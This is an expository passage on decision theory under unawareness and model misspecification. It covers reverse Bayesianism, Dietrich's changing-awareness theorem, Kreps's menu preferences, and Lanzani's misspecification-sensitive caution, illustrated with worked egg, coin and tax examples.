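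Even when the old model fits the data badly, people with a better-fitting model may not take over, because their model can lead to worse choices. In one example, people choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and their income equals their effort plus luck. They pay tax of about 17% on income up to 5.33 and about 92% on anything above that. The best effort is 4, but everyone chooses 5 because they wrongly think the tax takes a constant share of income, about 21%.

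Now suppose a few people realize that the rate might rise with income. All their data come from people with incomes around 5, where the rate jumps. Their new model allows only a smooth increase, so they conclude that the tax rises steeply everywhere. They cut their effort to 3 and earn even less, after tax and the cost of effort, than those who choose 5. Their better model dies out, and everyone goes back to working too hard.

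Sometimes the new model fits better but doesn't change what people do. Suppose a buyer makes an offer for an item that is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The item is worth 3.1 more to the buyer than to the seller, and the seller accepts any offer of at least the item's value to them. Buyers learn an item's value only if they buy it, and they don't realize that higher offers attract better items.

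| Offer | Average gain buyers expect | True average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 2.27 |

Buyers who always offer 2 see only items worth 1 or 2 to their sellers. They assume that an offer of 3 would get the same mix of items at a higher price. A few buyers might notice that sellers who ask for more have better items, a pattern that would explain the data better. But even these buyers have no evidence that offering 3 would be profitable, because nobody has bought one of the best items, so they go on offering 2.

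The outcome changes if buyers' tastes differ. Suppose the item is worth 1 more to half the buyers and 1 less to the other half. The keen buyers now offer 3 and get some of the best items, while the others still offer 2, although they would do slightly better offering 3. Buyers who suspect that price and quality are connected can confirm it from the keen buyers' purchases. They then raise their offers and do better, so the new model spreads. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group of similar people is therefore more likely than a varied one to keep a wrong model.

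A new model can even harm those who adopt it and still help others. Fudenberg and Lanzani's example is thalidomide, a drug doctors had used for insomnia. Some doctors noticed a similarity between patients with insomnia and patients with morning sickness and began giving the drug to pregnant women, with terrible effects on their babies. The disaster also revealed that thalidomide stops blood vessels from growing. Doctors already knew that stopping this growth would slow myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, but had been unsure which drugs could do it safely. They then used thalidomide against myeloma with great success, without having to change their minds about morning sickness.

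## Consequences not thought of and models not trusted

A doctor who prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness without thinking of birth defects lacked (d), the full list of possible states, acts and consequences. The doctor had no credence, high or low, that the drug would cause birth defects, so applying the SEU formula carefully wouldn't have helped.

From the outside, unawareness can look like a very low credence. A cook who is certain that eggs never carry salmonella takes no precautions against it, and neither does a cook who has never heard of it. But the first cook has a credence of 1 that this egg is free of salmonella, while the second has no opinion about that either. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, mentions a test that Schipper based on this difference. Agents who think an event impossible don't care what an act pays if it happens, but they do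 care what the act pays if it doesn't. Unaware agents care about neither. (The test is awkward to run, since offering people a bet on salmonella tells them about salmonella.)

Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, point out that a probability function can represent ignorance about which state on a list is the true one, but not ignorance of states missing from the list. They add that many critics of Savage replaced his single probability function with something looser but kept his complete list of states.

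A list of states can also be complete but too coarse. Dietrich imagines a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The list has a gap if the planner never thinks of tsunamis. Thinking of "a tsunami" but not of the direction it might come from fills that gap, but the planner still can't tell from the list that one coast is safer than another.

### Keeping the old ratios

An agent who thinks of a new possibility needs credences over the expanded set. Bayes' rule can't supply them, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities the agent had already considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory in which the old possibilities lose some credence to the new one but keep their relative likelihoods.

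A cook has a credence of 0.6 that an egg is good and 0.4 that it is rotten. The cook then hears of salmonella for the first time and assigns a credence of 0.2 to the egg being contaminated. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, whose credences become 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so "good" is still one and a half times as likely as "rotten". If a test later ruled out salmonella, the cook would apply Bayes' rule, dividing both numbers by 0.8 to get back the original 0.6 and 0.4. The name "reverse Bayesianism" comes from running this step backwards.

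The discovery can change what the cook should do. Suppose a contaminated egg looks and smells fine, so breaking it into the saucer doesn't reveal the contamination, and illness has a utility of −20.

| Act | Good | Rotten | Contaminated | SEU before | SEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | −20 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | −21 | 8.2 | 2.36 |
| Throw away | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.04 |

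The cook should now throw the egg away instead of using the saucer.

Karni and Vierø derive such a rule from axioms that connect an agent's preferences before and after a discovery. One of these, *invariant risk preferences*, requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way whatever acts are under consideration. Bets can also illustrate the idea behind keeping the ratios. A cook who would rather win $10 if the egg is good than if it is rotten has no obvious reason to change that preference on hearing of a third possibility in which neither bet pays.

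The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get. If salmonella got 0.02 instead of 0.2, the old credences would become 0.588 and 0.392, in the same ratio as before, and the saucer would still be the best act.

### When a new possibility changes the evidence

The philosopher Anna Mahtani has criticized reverse Bayesianism, as have Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. One objection is that thinking of a new possibility can change what an agent's existing evidence supports.

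Suppose the cook's credence in "rotten" was 0.05 until the kitchen began to smell sour. The cook thought that a rotten egg would certainly cause the smell, and that a kitchen with a good egg would smell like that 8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the credence in "rotten" rose to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08), or about 0.4. Then a friend mentions blocked drains, which had never occurred to the cook. If the cook now thinks that a kitchen with a good egg would smell sour half the time, the credence in "rotten" should be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.1. The odds of "good" against "rotten" rise from about 1.5 to 9.5. The best act also changes, because the bowl is better than the saucer whenever the credence in "rotten" is below 1/8.

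Defenders of reverse Bayesianism, such as Bradley, can answer that the cook should apply the rule to the credences from before the smell, 0.95 and 0.05, and then update on the smell with drains in mind. That gives the right answer here, but it requires the cook to remember which opinions rest on which evidence, and few people can. The friend's remark may also be evidence, since people tend to mention drains when they have some reason to suspect them.

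The rule also may not specify which ratios to keep, a difficulty like one Mahtani raised. Before hearing of salmonella, the cook had the same credence, 0.6, in "the egg is safe to eat" and "the egg smells fine". A contaminated egg smells fine but isn't safe, so the cook can't keep the ratios of both to "rotten". Keeping the ratio of "safe" to "rotten" gives 0.48 and 0.32, as before. Keeping the ratio of "smells fine" to "rotten" leaves "rotten" at 0.4, so the 0.2 for contamination must all come out of "safe", which falls to 0.4.

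Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the theory so that discovering a new consequence may also rule out states that the agent had previously thought possible.

### Savage's theorem for a changing list

Dietrich's theorem deals with the problem of which ratios to keep by defining exactly when a possibility survives a discovery. It extends Savage's theorem to agents whose lists of states and consequences differ from one *context* to another. In each context, the agent ranks the acts that it can then conceive of. The agent's preferences obey six axioms, modelled on Savage's, if and only if it maximizes expected utility in every context and three rules connect the contexts:

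- Events made up of states that appear in both contexts keep the ratios of their credences.
- Consequences that appear in both contexts keep their utilities, apart from a possible change of zero point and unit.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context to provide a fine scale for measuring the others.

With only one context, this is Savage's theorem.

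A state appears in both contexts only if the agent conceives of it in exactly the same way. If the cook's old state "good" did not include contaminated eggs, both old states remain and the cook must keep the ratio of credences between them. If "good" included both contaminated and safe eggs, the discovery splits it. Only "rotten" remains, and the first rule does not restrict the cook's credence in it. Either kind of egg could be in a kitchen with blocked drains, so thinking of the drains splits both old states. The theorem therefore also allows the cook to change the ratio of "good" to "rotten" in this case.

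This rule avoids the counterexamples, but it restricts agents less than reverse Bayesianism seemed to. Anyone applying it also has to decide what the agent's old states included, and the cook may be unable to say whether "good" used to cover contaminated eggs.

The theorem even lets an agent give different credences to the same event under different descriptions. In Dietrich's example, someone gives a credence of 0.3 to a war between two countries, then considers which country would attack and gives each attack a credence of only 0.05. This breaks none of the axioms, because "war" and "one attacks or the other attacks" are different events to someone who has not connected them. Dietrich also describes stricter agents whose credences never depend on the description, but it is hard to see how agents could meet that standard if they are unaware of the finer possibilities.

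Utilities may have to change along with credences. Suppose a traveller compares hotels, flights and meals two categories at a time, and each category has a better and a worse option. When comparing hotels and flights, the traveller finds the improvement from worse to better equally large in both. The same is true when comparing flights and meals. But when comparing meals and hotels, the traveller finds the improvement in hotels twice as large. Any two of these contexts satisfy Dietrich's second rule, but no fixed set of utilities fits all three.

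In one respect, Dietrich asks less of the agent than Savage did. Savage's agent must be able to divide the states into events as improbable as we like, which takes infinitely many states. Dietrich's agent can have just a few states at any time, as long as it could refine them if necessary. For instance, including the results of three die rolls would split each state into 216.

### Expecting the unforeseen

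So far, the agent has not expected any of its discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to agents who do expect one, like the cook in an unfamiliar kitchen who suspects that the list is incomplete. Such an agent has a credence that it will discover an unknown consequence, and it assigns a utility to consequences that it can't describe and that may not exist.

Suppose cooking an omelette is worth 8.2 if nothing unimagined happens, while toast is worth 5 for certain. If the cook's credence that something unimagined will happen is 0.1, the omelette is worth 0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1x, where x is the utility of the unimagined consequence. Toast is better if x is below −23.8. The cook could base the credence of 0.1 on how often strange kitchens have surprised people. A value for x is much harder to justify, because the worst surprise may be nothing like the earlier ones.

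People who expect unforeseen events may also give something up to keep their options open. In 1979, the economist David Kreps studied choices between menus, from which the agent later picks one item. Someone who knew what they would want tomorrow would value a menu as highly as its best item. Someone who prefers a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone behaves as if the value of each dish depended on a hidden state. Fish might be worth 10 and steak 4 in one state, and the reverse in the other. If the two states are equally likely, a menu with only one dish is worth 7 and the full menu is worth 10.

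Kreps proved that hidden states can explain an agent's ranking of menus if the ranking meets two conditions. First, adding items never makes a menu worse. Second, if adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't improve the larger one either. Many different sets of hidden states can explain the same ranking, but Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini later obtained an essentially unique set by considering menus of lotteries.

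However, the diner may have foreseen the hidden states. For example, they may want both dishes on the menu in case they catch a cold. To check, we could offer them a plan that covers every possibility they can name, such as "steak if I have a cold, and fish otherwise". If they would still pay more for the open menu, they are probably allowing for something they can't name.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

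An agent may also have every state on its list but distrust all the probabilities it can think of assigning to them. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes this from two milder kinds of uncertainty. Carla, the cook who considered only two possible rates of rotten eggs, can illustrate all three:

- *Risk*: Carla is sure that 5 in 100 eggs are rotten but doesn't know whether this one is.
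- *Ambiguity*: She is sure that the rate is either 2 in 100 or 8 in 100 but doesn't know which.
- *Misspecification*: She can think of only those two rates but suspects that both are wrong.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes misspecification, the third kind of uncertainty, as not knowing how a model's predictions might be flawed. Formenti explains how this differs from ambiguity without referring to true probabilities. Carla expects that enough evidence would make her settle on one of her models when she faces ambiguity, but she doesn't expect this when she faces misspecification.

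In the earlier discussion of learning, Carla never had such doubts. As Esponda and Pouzo note, most theories of learning with a wrong model assume that the agent never considers that the model might be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a way to choose for an agent who does. The value of an act f is

V(f) = minₚ { Eₚ[u(f)] + min_q c(p, q) }

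Here q ranges over the models the agent takes seriously, and p ranges over all probability distributions on the states. Eₚ[u(f)] is the act's expected utility under p. The penalty c(p, q) is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. It is as if an opponent saw Carla's act and then picked the probabilities to hurt her, but faced a penalty for moving them away from her models.

If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence of p from q, the formula simplifies to

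V(f) = min_q { −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)] }

A low λ means that the agent has little trust in its models, since the opponent then faces only a small penalty for departing from them. If λ is infinite, the agent trusts its set of models completely and judges each act by the model in the set that is worst for that act. Economists call this the *maxmin* rule.

The table compares four ways Carla could evaluate the bowl and the saucer, with the usual utilities.

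| Criterion | Bowl | Saucer |
|---|---|---|
| SEU, with equal credence in each model | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Maxmin over the two models | 9.2 | 8.84 |
| Fear of misspecification, λ = 5 | 7.94 | 8.81 |
| The same, but averaging over the models | 8.67 | 8.88 |

For the bowl in the third row, the worse model puts the chance at 8 in 100, and the calculation is −5 × ln(0.92 × e⁻² + 0.08) = 7.94. Carla would still use the bowl if she faced ambiguity alone, but under this criterion, fear of misspecification makes her use the saucer whenever λ is below about 12.

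These values do not come from a single credence. The opponent's best reply to the bowl is to make 39 in 100 eggs rotten, while the best reply to the saucer is to make only 11 in 100 rotten, because a rotten egg does less harm there. Carla's utilities already describe how she chooses between lotteries with known chances, and she shows extra caution only when she has to rely on her models. Someone who saw only this choice might mistake her for an SEU maximizer with more cautious utilities.

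The criterion follows from axioms about two rankings. In the first, one act is better than another only if it is better according to every model, after allowing for errors in that model, so many pairs of acts are left unranked. The second ranking covers every pair, because the agent has to choose. It agrees with the first wherever the first ranks a pair, and when the first doesn't favour an uncertain act over a sure consequence, the agent takes the sure consequence.

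Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider agents who don't meet this last requirement. These agents may average over their models, as in the last row of the table, instead of assuming the worst one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that if an agent suspects every model is false, the agent's credence in a model is credence that it is the best approximation available.

### Caution that depends on the record

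Nothing in the example justifies setting λ at 5. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the agent's caution depend on how well its models have fitted the data. The agent averages over its models, updates its credences in them by Bayes' rule, and sets

1/λ = L/(c × t)

where t is the number of observations and c is a constant that measures how tolerant the agent is. To find L, take the highest probability that any distribution in a much wider class gives to the data, divide it by the highest probability that any of the agent's models gives, and take the logarithm.

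Carla opened 30 eggs and found 12 rotten. Her best model put the rate at 8 in 100, so L/t is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.08) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.92), or about 0.39. If c is 1, λ falls to about 2.6 and she switches to the saucer. Using the saucer is the best act at the true rate, although she still has no model in which 40 in 100 eggs are rotten. If about 8 in 100 had been rotten, λ would have been very large and she would have kept using the bowl.

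Lanzani uses a coin to show what can go wrong without such caution. A gambler can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and staying out 0. The gambler thinks the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, but it is 0.6. The tosses fit 0.4 better than 0.9, so an SEU maximizer ends up always betting on tails. This gambler expects to gain 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average. With Lanzani's rule and any c below 0.2, the gambler eventually stays out. If the chance of heads were 0.4, the model would fit, the caution would fade, and the gambler would bet on tails and gain an average of 0.2 per toss.

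Lanzani proves that, in a broad class of problems, a suitable c can provide both advantages to within any margin we choose. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the safest act guarantees, and if one of its models is right, it does about as well as someone who knew the truth. The main condition is that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The c that works may differ between problems.

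How an agent reacts to a poorly fitting model can greatly affect its long-run behaviour. If an agent with a wrong model blames too much of the poor fit on bad luck, and its behaviour settles down, it will eventually act like an ordinary SEU maximizer. If it is too quick to distrust its models, it will end up preparing for the worst case that they don't completely rule out. Even with Lanzani's rule, behaviour may never settle. An agent may play safe, find that its models explain the results well, and trust them enough to try something bolder. If they explain the new results badly, it goes back to playing safe and the cycle begins again. Lanzani suggests that some cycles in monetary policy have this form.

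Taxpayers provide some further evidence. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40% of people had beliefs that fitted a simplified, linear tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. The gap could arise because people partly distrusted their own simplification, or because they formed their beliefs in one way for the study and planned their work in another.

### Whether evidence must support a single probability

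Savage's axioms rule out this kind of caution. As Formenti puts it, anyone who accepts them ought to act as if they had a single, definite probability function. The best argument for acting this way is that people who don't can behave very strangely when they receive new information.

Svetlova and van Elst quote a comparison of two coins by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. Extensive tests have shown that one coin is fair, and nothing is known about the other. Suppose a woman follows the maxmin rule, cares only about her average winnings, and puts the untested coin's chance of heads somewhere between 45% and 55%. She has a ticket that pays $100 if the two coins land the same way up. Because the tested coin is fair, the chance of a match is 50% whatever the other coin's chance of heads, so she values the ticket at $50 and refuses to sell it for $48.

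Someone then tells her that the tested coin has landed heads. The ticket now wins only if the untested coin also lands heads, so in the worst case it is worth $45, and she sells it for $48. She would also have sold it if the tested coin had landed tails. Before hearing the result, she wants to keep the ticket but knows that either result will make her sell it, so by her standards at that point she would do better not to listen. This assumes that she updates every probability in her range by Bayes' rule. An SEU maximizer with a credence of 0.5 would value the ticket at $50 throughout.

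In Formenti's account, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler reply that consistency isn't enough. A credence of 0.5 in heads rests on evidence for the tested coin, but only on having no reason to favour either side for the untested one. For many important questions, such as whether a war will break out, people have neither frequencies nor any natural symmetry to rely on, so any particular probability is to some extent arbitrary. Gilboa and colleagues think it may be more rational to admit this than to choose a number for the sake of consistency.

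Critics of using a single probability are right that evidence often fails to single one out, but Savage never claimed otherwise. He allowed reasonable people with the same evidence to differ. He and the critics disagree about whether someone in this position should settle on a number anyway. The alternatives also require arbitrary choices. Nothing about the untested coin supports a range of 45% to 55% over one of 40% to 60%, and an agent who fears misspecification has to choose λ or c.

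Within SEU, the remedy that worked for Dina with the rotten eggs would also work for Lanzani's gambler. With a starting credence of even 0.001 in the true chance of heads, the gambler would eventually have bet on heads and gained 0.2 per toss, which is better than staying out. This is easy to arrange for a coin because we can list all its possible chances of heads, but a central bank can't list every way an economy might work. When its models fail, the bank can use Bayes' rule alone only to find which one has failed least, while Lanzani's rule gives it a reason to be more careful before anyone has found a better model.
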